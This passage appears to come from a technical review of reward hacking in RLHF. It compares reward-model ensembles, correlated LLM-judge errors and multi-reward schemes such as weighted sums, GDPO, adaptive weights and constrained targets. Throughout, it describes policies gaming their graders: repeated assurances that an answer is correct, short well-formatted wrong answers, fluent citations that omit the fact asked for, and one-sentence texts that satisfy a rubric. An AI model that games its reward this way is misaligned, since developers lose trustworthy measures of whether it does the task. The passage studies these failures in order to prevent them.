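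Without a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, neither taking the ensemble's minimum score nor penalising disagreement among its members fully prevented over-optimisation. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to either method was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was clearly lower.

A developer could not have avoided over-optimisation by picking the best single reward model in advance. In best-of-n, the model that fit ordinary comparisons worst was not over-optimised, while some that fit them better were.

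The design favours ensembles in two ways. First, the labels were reversed at random, so the five models had no common mistake to learn, whereas human raters can share a habit, such as favouring long answers, that the models could all learn. Second, the large model that supplied the labels also judged the final text. If it favoured long answers, the small models would have learned to favour them too, and the resulting long answers would have counted as an improvement.

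Such a judge can miss factual errors, as the published sample answers show. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the four policies that used a cautious rule all named the right one, but they gave its distance as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles, so at least three of them were wrong about the distance. Their answers are less repetitive than those from single reward models, though, and Coste and colleagues describe the cautious rules' results as strong.

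### Varying the pretraining

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model may be too similar to correct each other's errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to error, and attributed this partly to the members' common starting point.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models by pretraining T5, an older Google language model, five times with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and model size. They then built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. For two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human choices.

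The table shows how often the text chosen by best-of-n, using the mean of the scores, beat the unoptimised model's text. Best-of-n chose from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for assistant answers. The judge was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same human choices.

| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
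| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Answers, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better in every row because reward models with the same pretraining tend to repeat each other's errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above a random summary. Models with the same pretraining scored those picks 1.96 points above a random summary, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points above. Some of the first model's errors therefore came from its pretraining. Even the 1.68 points may include errors that all the models share.

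The mean did better relative to the cautious rules here than in the tests by Coste and colleagues, perhaps because this search covered 64 candidates rather than 12,500. The mean performs worst when one member greatly overrates a text, which is much more likely to happen in a larger search.

In reinforcement learning, the benefit depended on the KL penalty. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for summaries from policies trained with the smallest reward models, again using the mean.

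| KL coefficient | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With a strong KL penalty, the ensembles made almost no difference. With the weakest penalty, they made the collapse less severe, but even the better ensemble scored well below a single reward model with a KL coefficient of 0.1. For reward models this weak, choosing a suitable KL penalty mattered more than adding members to the ensemble.

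Results were more encouraging with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. T5-XXL's scores for summaries kept rising as the penalty weakened. At a penalty of 0.01, they reached 1.73 with a single reward model and about 2.36 with either kind of ensemble.

However, T5-XXL was trained on the same human choices as the reward models it was checking. The team therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, a general Google model that had not seen those choices, to compare outputs from policies trained with the largest reward models. It also rated text from policies trained with ensembles above text from those trained with single reward models, but its judgements showed more reward hacking, because win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether PaLM-2 also missed some of the hacking.

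### Hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the policies' writing changed. They found five habits that an ensemble did not prevent, even when its members had different pretraining.

After training, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of the answers in the human preference data. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the raters had shown no particular liking for them. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated these preferences far beyond anything in the data.

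The researchers attribute these habits to errors that all the members share. But only three of the five policies trained on a single member wrote lists about half the time, and the policy trained on the mean still did so. An error may therefore remain after averaging even if it is weak in some members.

The other two habits appeared when the reward measured whether a news summary was consistent with its article. Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This can happen without any grading error, because a summary that leaves out the numbers can't get them wrong. Even an ensemble of perfect consistency graders would reward the omission, since none of them measures how much a reader learns. The remedy is to add a separate reward for that.

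### Averaging reward models into one

Ramé and colleagues propose averaging the weights of several reward models, so that only one model has to be run. The separate models must still be fine-tuned, but many developers already train several versions to find good settings.

Their experiments used Reddit summaries, with preference labels from PaLM-L, a large Google model, rather than from people. They fine-tuned up to ten small reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the order of the examples, the learning rate and other settings. A policy trained with the average of six won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single reward model. PaLM-L judged these comparisons, so the judge was again the source of the training labels.

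The team also used a held-out reward model that was larger than the ones used in training and was pretrained separately. Its scores rose and then collapsed during training, but they collapsed later when more models were averaged. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were the least accurate. Averaging the weights of two reward models worked better than averaging their scores. The researchers did not test larger ensembles of scores because of the computing required.

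Weight averaging needs reward models that share a pretrained model, and this sharing also limited the weaker ensembles in the T5 experiments. A developer therefore has to choose between a reward that takes little compute to run and members that are more likely to make different mistakes. Ramé and colleagues did not compare weight averaging with an ensemble of differently pretrained models, so their results don't show which choice gives better text.

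The more efficient ensemble in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* used three scoring layers on a shared model of 1.3 billion parameters. It offset the decline seen with a single reward model, as judged by a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters.

### Do judges from different developers make different mistakes?

Kohli's nine LLM judges were worth only about two independent ones, although they came from seven developers, which should give more independence than training one model five times. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The result held across four datasets of 1,000 items each. A human majority set the correct answers in three of them, and the fourth, RewardBench, has fixed labels. The last column comes from a simulation that keeps each judge's error rates but makes the errors independent.

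| Dataset and task | Effective number of judges | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, the same task with other texts | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, the more plausible of two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench, the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

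The best single judge did at least as well as the panel, but nobody could have identified it without the correct answers. For a developer without labels, the average judge is a fairer comparison. It was right on 67.5 per cent of MNLI items, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel can therefore protect against choosing a poor judge, though it rarely does better than a good one.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those verdicts, or one in eleven, were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Using unanimous verdicts as training labels would therefore let in many more errors than the number of judges suggests.

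Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between judges from different developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

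Part of the correlation may reflect ambiguous questions, since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. If 55 people choose one answer, 45 choose another and all nine judges choose the same answer as the 45, the analysis counts nine shared errors. But the effective number was still only 2.67 for the 179 items on which at least 80 per cent of people agreed. By a rough estimate from the same human labels, a panel of ten people would have been equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, so people share errors too, but apparently less than these judges do.

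*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a much larger comparison. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

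The researchers then estimated which features make two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more there, since two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often. The most accurate models, which a developer would most want as graders, are therefore also the most likely to share mistakes. Some of this may come from faulty answer keys, because two good models can both be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

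Even models from different companies may be the same model. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Their third dataset is closer to grading text. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. If that figure is right, any number of such graders would be worth at most about 1.5 independent ones. But the true correlation may be lower, because mistakes in the researchers' ratings look like errors that all the models share.

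*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events, but some of that correlation reflects events that nobody could have predicted. For example, three forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will all have the same error once it lands.

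None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training data. The models from different companies probably learned from much of the same internet text, and developers refine them in similar ways. The five T5 versions were trained on different samples of a single web collection, and even this modest variation, combined with different starting values, improved the ensemble. Graders with largely separate training data might be more independent, but coming from different developers is weak evidence that their data is separate.

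### Policies trained on a panel of judges

Shared errors on a fixed set of questions do not prove that training will exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested this directly by training a 4-billion-parameter policy to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the policy acted as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost as high as with a reward based on the correct answers.

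When training continued much longer, accuracy measured against the known answers collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer must be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. A panel of the policy itself and three models from other developers did not prevent the collapse.

The panel's scoring rule makes this result more striking. The reward was the average of the logarithms of the four probabilities, so a single very low probability reduced it sharply. If three evaluators give a solution a 99 per cent chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31 per cent. The policy therefore had to find, and did find, wording that worked on most of the panel without getting a very low probability from the rest.

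Giving the evaluator a small number of correct answers helped more than adding the three extra evaluators. In another run, the policy again evaluated its own answers, but the evaluation prompt included the correct answer for 1 per cent of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy fell only slightly. When the prompt included the correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy remained stable. Assurances that an answer is correct are less persuasive when the evaluator can compare it with the correct one. Open-ended writing has no correct answers, so a developer would need human judgements instead.

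Tests with human readers are rare. One exception is *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), which trained small models to write greetings. One reward came from an LLM judge and another from a process involving several LLM agents. Human experts rated each greeting from 1 to 3 on several qualities, and the model trained with the LLM judge had the highest average on all of them. This shows that a more elaborate reward doesn't necessarily produce text that readers prefer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using several models, because the two rewards also differed in other ways.

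Tencent's translation system at WMT in 2025 was trained on a reward that combined more than one grader, but it did far better in the automatic ranking than in the human one. Combining the graders may still have helped. WMT included no version trained with only one of them for comparison.

### When is an ensemble worth its cost?

An ensemble of five takes roughly as much compute to run as one model with five times as many parameters, so a fair comparison is with a larger single grader. The T5 results allow an approximate comparison, because five reward models with 770 million parameters each have 3.85 billion in total, somewhat more than a single 3-billion-parameter model. On summaries, the ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds won 85.0 per cent of comparisons and the single large model won 85.3 per cent. On assistant answers, the ensemble did slightly better, with 79.2 per cent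 against 77.9.

An ensemble of five of the smallest reward models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, won 72.1 per cent of comparisons on summaries, while a single model with 770 million parameters won 79.2 per cent. T5-XXL judged all these comparisons, and it may favour larger models of its own family. Still, the results give little reason to combine several weak reward models if a better one is available.

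Coste and colleagues argue the opposite, that an ensemble costs less to train than a larger reward model. The larger model needs a larger pretrained model, which may be too expensive or may not exist, whereas an ensemble needs only several fine-tuning runs. They also found that adding a fifth member to a four-member ensemble helped little. The cost argument applies to ensembles whose members share the same pretraining, but the ensembles that did best in the T5 experiments needed five separate pretraining runs, which few developers could afford for a large model.

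Ensembles are therefore most worth using when a developer already has the best available reward model, can fine-tune several versions with little compute, and keeps a moderate KL penalty. In the experiments, ensembles used under these conditions produced better text at the same level of optimisation, and collapse came later or was milder. Ensembles probably help most when the reward models' mistakes come from random noise in the labels, and least when the raters, or the pretrained model shared by all the members, have a consistent bias.

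Developers can check how independent their judges' errors are before adding more judges. Kohli found that about 200 items with known answers were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of judges, and advises caution if that number is less than half the actual number. For graders used in training, those items should include human judgements of text from the optimised policy, where the graders' errors may be more alike. If the correlation between nine judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.20, the panel would be equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2.

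## Does rewarding different qualities at once prevent reward hacking?

Rewarding a different quality can counter a bias that all the graders in an ensemble share, such as a preference for long answers. But each added reward also gives the policy another way to raise its total score, and in some experiments the policy did so through the easiest quality while getting worse at the hardest.

### The weighted sum

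Developers usually combine $K$ rewards into a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,r_k(x,y),$$

where $r_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. The training algorithm uses only the total. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to three pass-or-fail rewards, for correctness, format and length. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long earns 1 point, while a wrong answer that is tidy and short earns 2.

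A weighted sum can therefore mislead training even if every grader is accurate. In an invented example, a policy can either reason at length about a mathematics problem or guess immediately. When it reasons at length, it finishes within the limit 60 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the finished answers are correct. The rest of the time it runs out of space and fails on all three rewards (correctness, format and length). When it guesses, it always passes on format and length but is right only 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the average total reward for each approach.

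| Weights for correctness, format and length | Reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.68 | 2.10 |
| 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| 1, 1, 1, with format and length paid only for correct answers | 1.44 | 0.30 |

Reasoning gives a correct answer 48 per cent of the time, but guessing receives a higher total reward when correctness, format and length have equal weight. If correctness has twice the weight of each of the other two, the two approaches receive almost the same reward. If format and length are rewarded only when the answer is correct, reasoning receives a much higher reward than guessing.

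### A rising total with fewer correct answers

Something similar happened when Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems for *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Programs computed all three rewards, which were for correctness, format and length. An answer was correct if its final result matched the known one, and it passed on format if it consisted of a reasoning section followed by an answer section. The length reward stayed at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens, then fell, reaching zero at 3,000, the most tokens allowed.

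Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same problem, here in groups of eight. With equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. Once these were common, few groups contained a correct response, so the algorithm had little to learn correctness from.

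Yuan and colleagues describe this as a trap that keeps the policy from reaching a better balance of rewards, but their test results for this model suggest a simpler problem, which is that the total reward put too little value on correct answers. Adding the percentages for correctness, format and length gives 226 out of 300 for the policy trained with equal weights and 200 for the policy trained with their own method, although the second policy solved far more problems. The equal-weight policy had done better by the measure it was given, so a more effective search for the same total would not have helped.

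### Weights that change during training

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each reward $k$, it keeps a running average $\mu_k$, a running standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_k$. With the default settings for mathematics, it then computes three factors:

$$S_k=\ln\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_k)}\big),\qquad V_k=1+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+0.001},\qquad P_k=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_k}\big),$$

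where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the running averages. The factor $S_k$ is large for a reward that lags behind the others, $V_k$ for one that varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_k$ for one that has stalled or fallen. Multiplying them gives a priority $U_k=S_kV_kP_k$. The method rescales the priorities so that the new weights average 1:

$$w_k=\frac{K\,U_k}{\sum_j U_j}.$$

Suppose 20 per cent of responses are correct, 90 per cent pass on format and 90 per cent on length, and these rates are not changing. For correctness, $S$ is 2.43 and $V$ is 2.99. For each of the other two rewards, $S$ is 0.27 and $V$ is 1.33. $P$ is the same for all three, so it cancels out. The weights become 2.73 for correctness and 0.14 each for format and length. In the invented example, these weights would give reasoning 1.47 points and guessing 0.55.

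The next table gives the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of competition and textbook-style problems, as percentages.

| Training | Correct | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics. Raising the weight of correctness to 1.5 helped only partly, perhaps because a correct answer that failed on format and length earned no more reward than a wrong answer that passed on both. Adaptive weights raised accuracy, but scores were about 24 points lower on format and 25 points lower on length than with equal weights. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, only 43 per cent of the answers had the right format. Long reasoning often reached the token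 limit before the model had written its answer section.

The evidence that adaptive weights protect accuracy is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings, and average accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 per cent. Even the worst was far above the 37.5 per cent for equal weights. But the published result, 60.7 per cent, was the best of the 12, the median was 57.6, and two combinations fell below the untrained model. The main results come from single training runs, and AIME contributed only 30 different problems, so a single problem can change the AIME score by more than 3 points.

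Fixed weights do not always cause a collapse. DeepSeek-Math-7B started with an accuracy of 8.5 per cent, which training raised to 15.9 per cent with equal weights and 18.6 per cent with adaptive weights. Its format and length scores stayed at about 97 per cent with either method.

### Answers with good citations and the wrong content

Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when models wrote answers from three retrieved passages and cited them. One reward measured correctness and the other measured how well the citations supported the answer. Citing a relevant passage is easier than finding the right fact in it. In one case the answer was a person's name, Rob Davies. The model cited the passage that contained the name, but wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry instead of naming him.

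The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long explanations.

| Training | Correctness | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Fixed equal weights | 14.8 | 71.7 |
| Adaptive weights | 65.3 | 77.0 |

With equal weights, citations improved and correctness fell. The correctness score tripled with adaptive weights, but it came from an automatic check of whether the answer supported a list of expected claims, and the same check had supplied the training reward. The increase could mean that the answers were much better or that they exploited the check. Neither people nor a held-out grader judged the answers, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

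In a third experiment, on open-ended instructions, the choice of weights hardly mattered. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with adaptive weights. The rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence all came from one reward model, ArmoRM, and rose together. ArmoRM also evaluated the final text. Using several rewards offers little protection against reward hacking if one model produces them all, because a text that gets an undeservedly high score for one quality may also get one for the others.

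### Comparing responses on each quality separately

Reward weights are only part of the problem. GRPO also loses information when it adds up the rewards before comparing responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average total from each response's total and divides by the standard deviation. If the totals are 0 and 1, the responses get training weights of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, they get the same training weights, even though the better response now earns both rewards instead of one.

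GDPO reverses the order of these steps. For response $j$ in a group, it computes

$$A_j=\sum_{k}w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\bar r_k}{s_k},$$

where $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. A final step rescales these values across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. In the example, the responses with totals of 0 and 2 now get −1.41 and 1.41 before the final step, twice the weights for totals of 0 and 1.

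GDPO also gives more weight to a quality that few responses have. Suppose two of eight responses are correct but badly formatted, three are well formatted but wrong, and three fail on both. GRPO gives the correct responses and the well-formatted ones the same weight, 0.72. If GDPO counts both qualities equally, it gives a correct response 0.90 and a well-formatted one 0.67, before the final rescaling. This helps the model learn a hard quality as long as at least one response in the group has it. If none does, all eight get the same reward for that quality, so it contributes nothing.

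Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within the first 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit. Only at a weight of 0.25 did they clearly exceed it more often.

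A more effective change was to pay the length reward only for correct answers:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the answer is short enough and correct,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows how this affected DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME problems. A program compared the answers with known solutions, and nobody rated the quality of the writing.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
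|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination improved on the untrained model's accuracy, and it still removed most of the overlong answers. GDPO alone reduced the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it. Yuan and colleagues saw the same in their mathematics experiment, where GDPO with equal weights reached 52.5 per cent accuracy, 15 points above GRPO but still below the untrained model. Adding adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 per cent.

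Other teams soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, with a vision-language model supplying several scores.

Making one reward conditional on another works well when a program can reliably check the more important quality. It is riskier when an LLM judge does the checking. In the invented example, a worthless answer that wrongly passed the correctness check would earn all three points rather than one.

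### Rewards as thresholds

Many qualities matter only up to a point. Once a reply is short enough or close enough to the topic, raising its score for that quality further may not improve the text, or may make it worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) therefore set a target for each reward and stop the policy from exceeding it.

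The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward was METEOR, an overlap metric that counts synonyms as well as exact matches with the reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. When they trained policies on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, an evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the decline begins the proxy point.

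The proxy point for one reward depended on the level of the other, because the two were correlated. The researchers fitted a surface to the results of several runs and chose the pair of values with the highest predicted evaluation score, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Their most successful method then solves

$$\max_\pi\; v_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_k(\pi)=\theta_k\ \text{ for every reward }k,$$

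where $v_0$ is the negative KL divergence from the original model, $v_k$ is the policy's average for reward $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the target. In other words, the policy should change as little as possible while reaching the targets. In its basic form, the algorithm optimises

$$v_0(\pi)+\sum_k\xi_k\,\big(v_k(\pi)-\theta_k\big)$$

and adjusts each weight $\xi_k$ during training. If METEOR is below 0.23, its weight rises and the policy learns to score higher. If METEOR is above 0.23, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

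Averaged over five runs, this method scored higher in evaluation than fixed weights, even though the team had tuned the fixed weights with as many preliminary runs as it used to find the targets. It also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent too high or too low made the results worse, so the benefit depends on finding the right values.

The evaluation score averaged three measures of overlap with the reference reply and three of variety in the text. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it because raising either reward too far could lower the score, and say they did not intend it to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can hold several rewards near chosen values, but not that people preferred the conversations. To use the method to produce text for readers, a developer would need people to rate text from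 different stages of training, then set the reward targets at the values where those ratings peak.

Dai and colleagues later applied the same method to a single learned reward model, but they used another reward model to find the target, so the target reflects that model's errors. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines thresholds with a weighted sum, so a developer can trade some qualities against each other while requiring a minimum for the rest. But a minimum average still allows individual failures. A policy could meet a minimum average safety score of 0.9 if nine answers in ten score 1 and the tenth scores 0.

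### Rewards that level off

A developer can also keep the sum but change the scale of each reward, so that a very high score on one quality can't make up for a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does this for two reward models, one trained on preferences for helpful answers and the other on preferences for harmless ones. The transformed reward is

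$$u_k=\log\sigma(r_k-c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. As in reward-model training, the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the lead over the reference into the probability that a person would prefer the new answer on quality $k$. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is high only if the answer is likely to be better on both qualities.

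Suppose the reference scores 0 on both. Answer A is very helpful but harmful, and answer B is moderately good on both counts.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Probabilities of beating the reference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | 2.0 | 0.98 and 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.51 |

A has the higher plain sum, but B has a clearly higher transformed sum. Making A even more helpful would hardly change this, since the probability for helpfulness can rise only from 0.98 to 1. The gain from exploiting an error in one reward model is limited in the same way. The loss from a low score has no such limit, so training still pushes the policy strongly to improve its weakest quality.

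The paper reports that the transformation reduces reward hacking and makes the sum behave like a logical "and". The "and" behaviour follows from the formula, but whether it gives readers better answers depends on how accurate the scores are. A helpful but harmful answer will still score well on both qualities if the harmlessness model overrates it. The transformed reward will also barely distinguish good answers from excellent ones if the reference answer is poor, because most new answers will beat it easily.

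### What happened when people judged the results

The experiments by Yuan, Liu and Moskovitz and their colleagues all measured success with automatic checks. Human ratings are available for a summarisation model that Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained in 2017 both to score well on ROUGE and to imitate human summaries. Evaluators found its summaries far more readable than those of the model trained on ROUGE alone. Imitation discouraged the badly constructed sentences that ROUGE can overrate, so it served the same purpose as a second reward, even though it is not a separate grader.

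In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generation model with two rewards, separately and together. They used HPS, a reward model for human preferences, and GDino, which checks whether the requested objects are present. Training on HPS alone led to oversaturated colours, and training on GDino alone led to simple, less realistic scenes. Training on both gave more balanced scores, but the images still had extra limbs and distorted tennis rackets.

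The researchers found the reason by testing the rewards on 202 pairs of images. According to human annotators, one image in each pair had such a fault and the other did not. HPS gave the better image a higher score in 53 per cent of pairs, about what guessing would achieve, and GDino gave both images the same score in 71 per cent. Neither reward could discourage the faults because their scores hardly reflected them. Hong and colleagues then added a reward aimed at these faults, which scored the better image higher in about 80 per cent of pairs. Realism rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, while the score for beauty fell from 0.60 to 0.52. People labelled the image pairs but did not judge the images from the trained models.

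*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum of rewards with a set of targets for each prompt. The method generates many images in advance, keeps those that no other image matches or beats on every reward, and trains the model towards their scores. This avoids setting a target that is impossible for a particular prompt, which might push the model to exploit a reward's errors. When people judged the final images, they preferred those from this method almost 80 per cent of the time.

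Ba and colleagues also remove rewards that start to fail during training. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its prompt, predicted human preferences in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 88 per cent for the best reward in the study. When the team optimised CLIP alone for 400 steps, its score rose by 7 per cent and the best reward's score fell by 4 per cent. A vision-language model checks for early signs of such damage. If it finds them, the system drops the weak reward and returns to an earlier version of the image model. The human preference result is for the whole procedure, so it does not show how much each part contributed.

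### Which loopholes does another reward close?

A new reward closes a loophole if it gives a low score to texts that exploit the loophole, and measuring a different quality doesn't guarantee this. In an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, a reward for factual consistency led summaries to leave out numbers. Adding a reward for brevity would have made the omissions worse. An empty summary contains no errors and is as short as possible, so it could get full marks for both consistency and brevity. A reward for covering the article's main points would give it a low score.

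Adding a reward creates another loophole if the policy can easily satisfy it while failing at the main task. This happened with the format and length rewards in the mathematics experiments, and with the citation reward when answers did not address the question. It can also happen when the new grader is less accurate than the existing ones, as with CLIP, because the policy then has an easier target.

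Developers can check for some of these problems before training by applying the complete reward formula to a few worthless texts, such as an empty answer, a quick guess or a passage copied from the source. If any of them scores higher than a typical honest attempt, the formula needs changing. In the invented mathematics example, this test would have shown that guessing earned 2.10 points and reasoning 1.68. No list of worthless texts will be complete, so developers should also plot each reward separately during training. In the experiment with equal weights, the total alone suggested steady progress, but the correctness curve showed accuracy falling by almost two thirds in five steps.

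Separate curves can reveal a problem only if one of the rewards measures it. The HPS and GDino scores could not have exposed the distorted tennis rackets, which the researchers found by looking at the images.

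## Do rubrics made of many criteria prevent reward hacking?

In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write artificial abstracts of biology papers from lists of eight features. The reward was the share of those features that a second language model recognised in the text. One list included neuroscience, fruit flies, laboratory experiments, behavioural data and four other features. For that list, the model scored eight out of eight with one sentence about whether altering spatial memory formation preserves synaptic plasticity in fruit fly larvae. The real abstracts averaged about 300 tokens.

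None of the eight criteria required the text to read like an abstract. As the reward rose during training, the MAUVE score collapsed. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles real ones. To prevent this collapse, the team used best-of-n before reinforcement learning to select, for each list of features, the abstract that matched the most. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the model to imitate these abstracts. The model followed the lists about as well as before, and its MAUVE score stayed high. People did not rate the abstracts.

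### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric divides quality into many small rewards. In training, each prompt usually has its own rubric, written by a person or a language model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the score as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|},$$

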